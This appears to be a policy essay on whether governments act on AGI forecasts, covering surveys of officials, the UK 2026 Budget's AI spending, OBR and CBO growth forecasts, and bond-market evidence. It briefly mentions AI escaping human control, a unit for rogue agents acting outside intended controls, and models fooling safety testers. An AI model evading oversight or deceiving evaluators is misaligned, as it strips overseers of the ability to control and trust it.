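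The cost of the neglected step matters too. Suppose a precaution is cheap, such as hiring ten specialists, so that believers would neglect it with probability 0.2 and unbelievers with probability 0.7. Neglecting it then lowers the estimated probability of belief to 22%, but taking it raises the estimate only to 73%, because 30% of unbelievers would take it too. Officials therefore give the best evidence of belief when they take expensive precautions, and the best evidence of disbelief when they neglect cheap ones.

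### What security officials say in confidence

The most direct evidence comes from an American survey reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 practitioners answered it in confidence. Some 87% of them were serving or former US government staff, including retired generals and former senior officials of the National Security Council. The researchers asked when "AGI-like" systems would emerge, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected such systems by 2035. The median for the move to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said it would never happen.

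The respondents were worried as well. They gave a median probability of 33% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

The respondents probably have shorter timelines than their colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, recruited them through its own networks and respondents' recommendations, and 85% of them deal with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare the respondents' dates with two forecasts from the early end of the range and write that they are close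 to those of professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 under a stricter definition.

Some of the headline findings are overstated. The researchers say that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they themselves would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so 61% is about 34 people, nine of whom put the risk and their limit in the same band. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33%, which does not support that claim.

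Even so, the survey suggests that some people inside government take the forecasts seriously, and the written comments suggest what stops them from acting. One respondent said of the security establishment, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Another complained that it "does not yet feel the AGI". Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. Respondents also said there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. These answers are consistent with some officials believing the forecasts but lacking the means to act, and working with colleagues who don't believe them or haven't thought about them.

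Several respondents also expressed disbelief in their comments. They dismissed AGI as a useless idea for policy or accused companies of stretching its definition to attract investment. One wrote that the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work.

Outside experts expect the obstacles to last. Only 5% of the foreign policy specialists CFR surveyed thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. But they were predicting how governments would behave, and most did not have to make the decisions themselves.

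### What legislators say

No comparable survey of legislators on timelines seems to exist in Britain or the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. The surveys covered what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, but not when AGI would arrive. Large majorities expected more surveillance and misinformation. Yet 57% thought they were unlikely to face a decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one.

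Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov finding that 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. By early 2026 there was some sign of concern about control. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) includes a poll of 102 MPs on which argument against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. Fraud and abuse came first with 31%, followed by the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do irreversible harm, with 29%. Job losses were well behind. But Teneo is a communications firm that advises companies on winning arguments, and the question was about what would sway MPs in general, so an MP could choose an answer without believing it. In the United States, 57% of the congressional aides polled wanted a mixture of federal and state regulation of AI, according to results that the Institute for Family Studies published in February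 2026, but this doesn't show when they expect AGI.

ControlAI's meetings suggest that many legislators have not reached a view. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks, and had few staff with time to study it. One aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Some legislators thought technology executives were exaggerating to attract investment, and one was sure that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. Others accepted the warning but did not know how to act on it, including a parliamentarian who asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" As a campaigner, García Martínez has reasons to describe legislators as uninformed but easy to persuade, though the aide's remark about ChatGPT does not make the campaign look good.

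The broadest evidence on Congress comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, an amateur study published by a LessWrong contributor in January 2026. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements about AI and another to score them. Roughly 20 of the 535 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those spoke mainly of beating China. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. The scores are noisy, and a member's silence doesn't show disbelief. A reader with experience in politics pointed out in reply that statements don't prove belief either, because a member can profess concern about a problem and vote against every bill that addresses it, using the flaws found in any bill as an excuse.

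*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 House roundtable where members said they were worried but expected little from Congress. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense limits, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the witnesses whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, another Republican, called one company's factory system the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and later asked how districts could attract AI firms. Frost's despair may be sincere, but he risked little by voicing it, since his party was in the minority and could blame the other side for the result.

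### What former officials say about private meetings

Former officials can describe conversations that outsiders never hear, but they also have records to defend. Ball would not discuss particular meetings, but he told Wiblin that White House talks about catastrophic risks often began from the premise that only a series of partial solutions existed. The real question, he said, then became "what kind of risks are we just willing to silently tolerate". On this account, officials had thought about extreme dangers and decided to accept some of them, which sounds more like discounting than disbelief.

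Ball's own conduct also fits discounting, because he became willing to accept more regulation as his estimate of the technology rose. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In 2025, impressed by new models that reason through problems step by step, he supported its successor, SB 53.

But Ball helped to write the policy he was describing and now argues against heavier regulation for a living. His account of sober colleagues weighing risks makes their restraint look deliberate, when some of it may have been neglect. Buchanan, who spoke about the Biden White House soon after leaving it, also had reason to justify his government's caution. Papers from the meetings would be better evidence, but governments usually keep them closed for years. British cabinet papers normally stay closed for twenty years, and by then the shorter forecasts will long since have proved right or wrong.

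## What do public budgets show?

A chancellor has to publish the government's spending plans at once, whatever ministers say in private. The British Budget of 28 October 2026 is a good test case because a minister had given a strong warning about AI just before it. Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI and attending cabinet, spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and said the government took the industry's warnings "extremely seriously" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Sixteen days later, the new chancellor, John Healey, had the chance to fund a response. Andy Burnham's warning to MPs came a month after the Budget, so it would be unfair to judge Healey's figures against it.

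### The AI lines

Healey announced most of his AI package four days before the Budget, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). On Budget day, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), an article in the newspaper City AM, reported two more spending items, a £40 million unit to address rogue AI agents and £24 million for cyber security in public services.

| Line | Amount | What it pays for |
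|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million extra | Testing frontier models, research, technical standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting AI systems that act outside their intended controls, and responding to them |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
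| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British innovators |
| Public-service cyber security | £24 million | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million extra | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research on jobs | £10 million a year | Understanding how AI will change work |

Only the funding for research on jobs is given as an annual amount. The other lines are totals with no stated period, so AISI's £120 million could mean £120 million next year or £30 million a year for four years.

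Journalists gave different totals for the package, depending on when they wrote and what they included. On 24 October, EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million of itemised spending, including £415 million for the four security programmes announced that day. Two days later, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) evidently described the same list, since the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre together cost £130 million. Koopman's two extra budget lines bring security spending to £479 million and the whole package to £685 million. The total is therefore about £500 million for security alone and about £700 million for security and industry together.

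City AM reported "more than £700m", still at least £15 million above that sum. The funding for research on jobs may explain the gap. If EconoTimes counted one year of that funding and the Treasury counted three, the total would be £705 million.

Observers can also easily mistake old money for new. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reproduces a post in which The Spectator said the Chancellor had announced a "sovereign AI unit". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set up the unit almost a year earlier, in November 2025, with up to £500 million, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). Adding that sum to October's package would nearly double the government's apparent response.

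### Testing, defence and industry

The spending that best fits a belief in much more powerful AI is AISI's £120 million and the £40 million for rogue agents, which together make up 23% of the package. A minister who expected AI to remain ordinary office software would have little reason to fund either. The agents unit also came soon after a public warning. On the day of Narayan's speech, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials were then only beginning to work out how to respond, and by the end of the month Healey had set a budget for that work.

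Cyber defence receives £154 million. Britain would need much of this spending however AI developed, and in January the government had already published a £210 million plan to protect its own systems. The new programmes use AI, and two earlier pilots had helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. Those results are a reason to buy the tools now, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could still approve all of the cyber defence funding.

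The biosecurity money is harder to classify. Ministers describe the new laboratory as part of AI safety, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) acknowledges that capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". But the laboratory's first job is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. It will not test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. The other £65 million would be just as useful against a natural pandemic. This spending is sensible preparation for a danger that AI may increase, but it is weak evidence of when officials expect that to happen.

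About £206 million, or 30%, is left for industry, skills and other areas, including chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. Healey also offered priority grid connections to important data centres whose operators create local jobs and protect water supplies. A government pursuing ordinary economic growth could adopt these measures as easily as one that believes in AGI.

Most of the money for wider adoption comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. It provided £2 billion for the government's AI action plan for 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. That paid for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for research, an adoption fund for public services, and university courses and fellowships. AISI's part was £240 million, or 12%, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's share of the October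 2026 package was nearly 18%, so testing's share of the AI budget grew, although the two packages cover different things.

### Beside the energy payment

Healey's main concern was the cost of living, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the summary published on the day, the government promised £100 in 2027 to each of up to 20 million households in England, or up to £2 billion in total. Similar support for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would raise the total to about £2.4 billion if it costs the same per person. Healey also extended a VAT cut on electricity to July 2027, prolonged a cut in fuel duty and added £1.5 billion for social and affordable housing.

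The English energy payment alone is 17 times AISI's new funding, about 12 times the combined sum for AISI and the agents unit, four times all the security lines, and three times the whole AI package. A critic and a defender of the government could each find a ratio in the same Budget to support their case. The ratio also depends on the period, because the energy payment falls entirely in 2027 while AISI's £120 million covers four years. If the £120 million is spread evenly, the energy payment is 67 times AISI's new funding for that year.

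These ratios don't measure how seriously ministers take AI. A cash payment costs more when more people receive it, but testing a model costs AISI the same whether the results protect one town or the whole country. AISI's £120 million is £6 for each household eligible for the energy payment. People also spend far more on heating than on smoke alarms, even though they take the risk of fire seriously. The energy payment is also a poor measure of the government's priorities. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, called the energy support badly targeted in *Budget balancing act leaves families braced for tough winter*. If so, some of the £2 billion will go to people who could have managed without it.

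The comparison suggests that the government could have afforded more for AI. Healey paid for the energy measures by raising a tax surcharge on banks from 3% to 6% for fifteen months. *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) also shows £15 billion of room in 2029–30 under the rule that taxes must cover day-to-day spending. Spending the whole AI package in that one year would use less than 5% of that margin. A chancellor who could find £2 billion for energy bills could have found another £200 million for AISI, even with the OBR forecasting an average of £14 billion a year in extra debt interest, so Healey either thought the extra money unnecessary or did not know what it would buy.

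The science budget is a fairer comparison because it covers similar people and years. DSIT is responsible for £58.5 billion of public research and development between 2026–27 and 2029–30. AISI's £240 million and the additional £120 million amount to 0.6% of that, assuming AISI spends both within the period. DSIT also reports up to £2 billion for quantum technologies, more than five times AISI's total, and a commitment to buy large, useful quantum computers by the early 2030s. The quantum funding shows that the British government will commit large sums years in advance on a technological forecast, at least when it expects the technology to bring growth. The gap between quantum and AISI funding does not prove that ministers have their priorities wrong, because building machines costs more than testing software.

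### Whether small sums mean disbelief

The government spends 0.6% of the science budget on understanding AI, which a critic might take as a sign that it does not really fear losing control of the technology. AISI's defenders can reply that the institute is short of skilled people, not money. It has just over a hundred technical staff, and the 2025 settlement gave it an average of £60 million a year. That is up to £600,000 for each of them, though the money also has to pay for computing, other employees and outside research. AISI competes with AI companies for staff, so doubling its budget would not quickly double the number of good testers. The government has had to design its institutions around this problem. It is setting up the Biosecurity Lab as an independent non-profit organisation, partly so that the lab can recruit from industry and move quickly, and the Cabinet Office cites AISI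 as a precedent for the recruiting.

The shortage of experts explains why AISI can't become ten times larger by next year, but not why a government that expects dangerous AI in the 2030s would leave the supply of experts as it is. A government that expects it in 2038 has time to pay for doctorates, build university groups and offer salaries that bring people back from industry. One that expects it in 2028 has a better excuse, because nobody can train a new generation of specialists by then. Either government could buy more computing now.

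Narayan gave a historical argument for starting small. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He called it "a modest beginning, and insufficient to the scale of the challenge", but thought it established that the state should protect people from the harms of new technology. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. His example supports building an institution early, even a tiny one, but it is less reassuring about the institution's size, since mills spread over decades and the inspectorate could grow with them. If AI begins to improve itself within a few years, AISI may not have time to do the same.

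Budgets also leave out some of the most powerful precautions. If Parliament made companies submit their models for testing, or gave a regulator the power to block a release, the companies would bear most of the cost, and the Treasury would pay for little more than some lawyers and engineers. Narayan has told companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control. That request costs the government nothing, and without a law behind it companies may ignore it. A government with a small AI budget could therefore have more legal power to stop a release than one with a large budget.

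Private contributions make public spending look even smaller. OpenAI has offered the Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has offered up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Together, these offers could be worth twice the government's contribution to the lab, and more than its new money for AISI and the agents unit combined. Credits for a company's own products probably cost it less than their face value, and they tie the lab to the companies that supply them. Those ties matter less for vaccine research than they would for AISI, which has to judge the same companies' models.

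DSIT had not taken some steps that would have cost almost nothing, such as adding a risk to a list, and this is better evidence for critics. In March 2026 its register had ten principal risks, including the sudden closure of a research university, a shortage of digital skills and long outages of public websites. None concerned the loss of control over advanced AI, although DSIT was then in charge of AISI. DSIT reports AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust", and its only key indicator there was the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. However, the register covers threats to the department's own goals, and it predates Burnham's government. It may reflect what managers were used to monitoring more than what AISI's staff or ministers believed.

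The October package did include one cheap precaution, £10 million a year for officials to study how AI is likely to change jobs and how the country should prepare. Narayan had promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost" of the change, but this money will fund research rather than support for people who lose their jobs. Still, mass displacement has not yet appeared, and a serious study now could save a good deal of money and confusion later. Like other cheap steps, the study is only mild evidence that the government believes what it says about AI.

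### How AISI's money has grown

A government that believed AI was becoming more dangerous would increase its spending as the evidence came in. AISI's budget has grown. Its forerunner, a taskforce on frontier AI, began in 2023 with £100 million. The 2025 Spending Review provided £240 million over four years, and Healey's extra £120 million raises that to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. Since more than half of 2026–27 had passed before the announcement, AISI may spend the extra money over the last three years, which would bring its budget for those years to about £100 million a year.

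The timing of the increase may be more informative than its size. Healey increased a four-year settlement by half during its first year, without waiting for the next Spending Review. Officials may have given powerful AI a low probability in 2025 and raised their estimate as the models improved. Or ministers may have read alarming headlines and wanted to be seen responding. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

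It is also unclear whether 50% growth is enough if models are now improving nearly twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic. AISI's workload may not grow at exactly that rate, but more capable models take longer to test and can fool testers in more ways. AISI's staff may also have grown more slowly than its funding. DSIT reported more than a hundred technical staff in July, and Narayan gave a similar figure in October. But hiring takes months after new funding arrives, and "over a hundred" could conceal some growth.

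For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, under its earlier name. OpenAI's promised credits for a single British laboratory are worth more than ten times that. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it opened its AI Office in 2024. That is 40% more than AISI, but the two headcounts are not directly comparable because the office's staff were also to enforce the EU's AI Act and promote European AI, as well as study dangerous models. Both plans were made well before the advances of 2026.

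The October Budget also made no large changes to British spending. The Resolution Foundation noted that Healey had put off the big decisions on tax and spending until 2027. In his *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey told MPs that a ten-year plan and a new Spending Review would carry his approach forward. Ministers will already have Burnham's evidence and the AISI directors' letter when they settle that review, so they could no longer say the warning came too late if they left AISI's funding at about £90 million a year.

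## What do official economic forecasts assume about AI?

Healey built his Budget on the OBR's forecast of growth and tax revenue. Governments use such forecasts to decide how much to borrow, whether to raise taxes and what they can promise future pensioners. Errors in either direction are expensive, so a forecaster who expected AI to transform the economy within ten years would have good reason to include that in the forecast. The government bases its plans on the OBR's figures, but because the OBR is independent, they don't show what ministers believe.

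The most important assumption is productivity growth, the rate at which output per hour of work rises. *Budget 2025 how to cure the UK's low productivity* (2025), a London School of Economics article, estimates that lowering annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points could add roughly £7 billion to borrowing by 2029–30. Healey's margin against his main fiscal rule in that year is £15 billion, so revising growth down by 0.2 points would use up nearly all of it.

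### The British forecast

The central forecast in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, has AI raising productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year by the medium term. Overall productivity growth dips to 0.7% in 2027, mainly because of energy prices, and recovers to 1.1% in 2031. The economy grows by about 1.5% a year, and public debt stands at 96% of GDP in 2031–32. The government is therefore already counting on AI to some extent, but only for a modest improvement to a slow economy.

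The OBR's 0.2-point estimate dates from November 2025, when it also considered effects of less than 0.1 and as much as 0.8 points. Most of the benefit would probably come in the second half of the following decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR kept its underlying productivity judgement in October 2026. It had completed the main economic forecast on 8 September, before AISI's letter and most of the autumn's mathematical discoveries.

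The OBR had some reason not to revise its estimate, because it forecasts output rather than what models can do in a laboratory. Only 30% of British businesses told official statisticians in September that they used any AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication has grown at 7.6% a year since late 2024, up from 1.3% in the preceding period. But growth in output per worker also picked up sharply in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably contributed little. The OBR says it will keep watching the evidence.

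When it promotes AI, the Treasury has cited a higher range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The bottom of that range is twice the OBR's central estimate. *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, a study by the consultancy BCG, estimates 0.3 to 0.8 points and notes that this is below the OECD's scenarios for Britain. The Treasury can cite both the OECD and the OBR without contradiction, because the OECD was estimating what AI could add under various assumptions about how widely firms adopt it, while the OBR has to choose the single figure it thinks most reasonable. But the middle of the OECD range is 0.65 points above the OBR's figure. Scaling up the OBR's sensitivity test suggests that this much extra growth would cut annual borrowing by about £65 billion by 2030–31, a reduction no chancellor has budgeted for.

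### Fifty years ahead

Long-range projections are a better test because they cover the period in which most forecasters expect AGI. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4% a year for fifty years, with AI's effect increasing over time. Spending on health and pensions will still grow faster than tax revenue, and debt will reach about 300% of GDP by the 2070s, as an OBR official told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

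The OBR also modelled a scenario in which productivity grows about 0.4 percentage points a year faster, at roughly 1.8%, partly because AI might have a larger effect. That is still below Britain's average of about 2.5% between 1975 and 2007. After 50 years, GDP is 17% above the baseline and, if governments don't spend the proceeds, debt is lower by about 120% of GDP. If public spending keeps pace with the larger economy, debt is only slightly below the baseline. David Miles of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that holding debt steady would take productivity growth of about 2.2%, "and we would have to not spend it all".

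AI might also help by making hospitals more productive. Health spending rises from 8% to 13% of GDP in the baseline, largely because the OBR expects health care productivity to lag behind the rest of the economy. If better technology or tighter cost control removed the resulting cost pressure, health spending would reach only about 9%.

In the OBR's most drastic AI scenario, AI replaces workers or weakens their bargaining power, so wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, while profits rise by the same amount. Because the average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, this shift reduces tax revenue by 3.8% of GDP, which is close to what the government collects in corporation tax from onshore companies.

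GDP in this scenario is no larger than in the baseline. That isolates the effect on tax, but it means the OBR has one scenario in which the economy grows somewhat faster and another in which AI halves labour's share without raising output. AI that could do most people's jobs would presumably change both growth and wages, and might do so in much less than 45 years.

### The American forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces budget forecasts for Congress, expects even less. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) names wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth, but an ageing population offsets it. AI leaves output only 1% higher in 2036, Fortune (2026) reported, which is about 0.1 points a year. Slides published with the outlook by CBO (2026) show the economy's potential growth slowing from 2.1% a year in 2026–30 to 1.8% in 2031–36, because productivity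 grows more slowly in the later years. CBO thus expects productivity to lose speed in the very decade when prediction markets expect AGI. For the years after 2036 it gives no figure for AI at all, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

The Trump administration assumes that the economy will grow by 3% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Gains from AI appear to account for a significant part of the difference, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), and they help the administration to project that the deficit will halve over ten years. This is the clearest case of a government building optimism about AI into its fiscal plans. But the United States has grown at 3% for long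 periods before, so the assumption implies a strong decade rather than a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

CBO's director thinks 3% growth would not be enough to steady the debt. Doing so through growth alone would take 5–6%, which is "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). A rough calculation gives a similar number. With a deficit of 5.8% of GDP and debt of 101%, the debt ratio holds steady only if GDP grows by about 5.7% a year before adjusting for inflation. If the director's figure also includes inflation, inflation would account for around two points of it, and the gap with the administration would be narrower than it looks.

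In one of eight alternative projections, CBO assumed that annual productivity growth would be 0.5 percentage points higher, and debt rose no further than 113% of GDP, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). CBO did not attribute the extra growth to AI alone, and its debt projections have since worsened.

### What compounding does to debt

Small differences in growth rates become large over time, and a short calculation shows how far official assumptions are from a transformed economy. Suppose that a government starts with debt of 96% of GDP, pays 2% interest after inflation, and otherwise balances its budget. Each year the debt ratio changes as follows:

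new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

The first row of the table uses the OBR's growth rate. The second replaces the 0.2 percentage points of growth that the OBR attributes to AI with 1.3, the top of the OECD's range. The third shows a slower transformation than the last, which uses 30% a year, a common benchmark for "explosive growth" in research on transformative AI.

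| Annual growth | GDP after 10 years | GDP after 20 years | Debt after 10 years | Debt after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (OBR) | 1.16 times today's | 1.35 times | 101% of GDP | 106% of GDP |
| 2.6% (top of OECD range) | 1.29 times | 1.67 times | 91% | 85% |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 45% | 21% |
| 30% | 14 times | 190 times | 8% | Under 1% |

Moving from the OBR's assumption to the top of the OECD range lowers debt by about 20% of GDP after twenty years. That would change several chancellors' plans, but the economy would still be recognisable. At 30% growth, the national debt and most of what finance ministries currently argue about would stop mattering within a decade. Growth of 30% may well be impossible for the physical reasons sceptics give, but even 10% growth would make today's fifty-year pension projections useless.

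The table unrealistically keeps the government's borrowing rate at 2% however fast the economy grows. Lenders might not agree to that rate.

### What bond markets imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that they would not. Their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which developed from an online essay of January 2023, proposes a way to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In either case borrowers compete for scarcer savings, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise before the AI arrives. In simplified form:

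real interest rate = impatience + (γ × growth in consumption) + annual risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people become richer. With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, consumption growth of 1.5% gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Real yields on British government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 averaged roughly 2% in the first three months of 2026, according to the OBR. Anyone who confidently expected explosive growth in the 2030s should demand a much higher rate.

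The test is much weaker at detecting modest probabilities. If investors see a 10% chance that 30% growth begins immediately and otherwise expect 1.5%, then with the same values for impatience and γ, the yield on a twenty-year bond rises only from 2.5% to about 3.1%. The rise is small because nearly all the bond's value comes from the 90% chance that growth stays at 1.5%. At a 50% chance of 30% growth, the yield would be about 6%. Bond prices are therefore evidence that investors do not think a transformation is likely soon, but not evidence of whether they put the chance at 10% or 0.1%.

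Long-term real yields in Britain and the United States have risen since 2023, as the theory would predict if investors increasingly expected transformative AI. But governments have also borrowed heavily, and the OBR links this year's rise in British debt costs to the war in the Middle East. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks. Under the standard theory, this means investors had either lowered their expectations for growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. The study covers only a few releases and ends before the advances of 2026.

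Critics of the interest-rate argument point out that investors can be wrong. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone who knows better could profit by betting against long-term bonds. But such a bet may lose money for years before it pays off, and someone who expects human extinction would not expect to be alive to spend the profit.

A more serious difficulty is that savers may not care about average growth. If people expect AI to enrich company owners and make their own jobs worthless, they may save more while they still have wages, which would push interest rates down. Real rates also move for many other reasons. According to the OBR, the interest rate on British government debt in peacetime has ranged from more than ten percentage points below the economy's growth rate to as much as ten above it. Chow and his colleagues show that countries with higher expected growth have tended to have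 higher real rates, but none of those countries expected 30% growth.

The Trump administration has drawn the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI justifies lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan reported that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, made the same case. They argue that higher productivity holds down prices, which allows the central bank to lower rates. This may be right for a year or two if output rises before people start to spend their expected gains. It is harder to defend over twenty years, because a lasting boom would also increase the demand for capital.

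For AI to pay off the national debt, growth would need to outpace borrowing costs, and fast growth alone does not guarantee that. If the economy grew by 30% a year and the government had to pay 31% interest on everything it owed, debt would rise to 104% of GDP after ten years, rather than fall to 8%, and would reach 112% after twenty. In practice Britain would do better than this, because much of its existing debt has decades left at rates already agreed.

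### What a central forecast is for

Forecasters have a good answer to the charge that they are ignoring AI. The law requires the OBR to judge whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets, so it must produce one precise forecast from the middle of a wide range of outcomes. A 10% chance of a transformed economy barely moves that midpoint. Caution is also sensible because a government that spent the proceeds of an AI boom in advance would be in serious trouble if the boom never came.

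This defence works well for the October outlook, which covers five years. It is weaker for the fifty-year projections, because the expert panel's answers suggest that AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2075. The OBR could reply that AGI might raise growth only slowly, and that its long-range scenarios are illustrations of where current policies lead, not forecasts. Both points are fair, but they make it more important to include a wide range of scenarios.

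The OBR's methods for showing uncertainty are not designed for unprecedented events. It gives a one-in-five chance that growth in 2027 will exceed 2.25%, a figure it derives from its past forecasting errors. None of those errors was caused by AGI, so the figure does not account for AGI's possible effect on growth. The OBR acknowledges that future uncertainties are likely to differ from past ones.

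Outside researchers have gone further than the official forecasters. Dynan and her co-authors model four futures for the American budget, the worst of which includes major and permanent job losses. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, starts from CBO's projection that debt will reach 175% of GDP by 2056 and adds effects that budget models usually omit, such as people living longer because of AI and governments spending more on defence. AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion before such effects offset some of the saving, according to *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026). Even the full amount is only slightly more than the government will borrow in 2026. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* also concludes that AI is unlikely to change the path of the debt much. Much of this work still describes an economy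 similar to today's.

Legislators have shown little interest in such scenarios. Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors and a former director of CBO, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with AI's effect on taxes and spending, although members were debating AI safety. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute wants the OBR to publish a second, more speculative forecast at every Budget. The proposal is meant to capture the effects of the government's growth policies, but a second forecast would also suit AI.

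The OBR already has most of the models it would need for a transformative scenario. They cover faster productivity growth, a falling wage share, and how interest rates respond to rising debt. Running them together, with much larger numbers and over ten years instead of fifty, would take little extra work. The results would show a chancellor whether the tax system could support displaced workers in the years after wages started to fall but before revenue from taxes on profits rose enough to compensate.

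## What have governments done about advanced AI, and what prompted them?

Most government measures on advanced AI in 2026 were voluntary, and most came after something had gone wrong. There are two large exceptions. The US Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI based only on forecasts, and the European Union can now fine the makers of frontier models under a law it proposed before ChatGPT existed. Whether a measure creates a legal duty matters because a company can drop a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive.

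### The United States

Section 1535 of the annual U.S. defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The secretary of defence had to set it up by 1 April 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so the report was not yet due at the start of December 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass". According to the legal publication Lawfare, they must forecast how AI will develop, assess rivals' progress and draw up policies to reduce the risks. The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for parts of the act, adds that the work explicitly includes AGI "development trajectories and timelines". In July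 2025, Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar body called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025).

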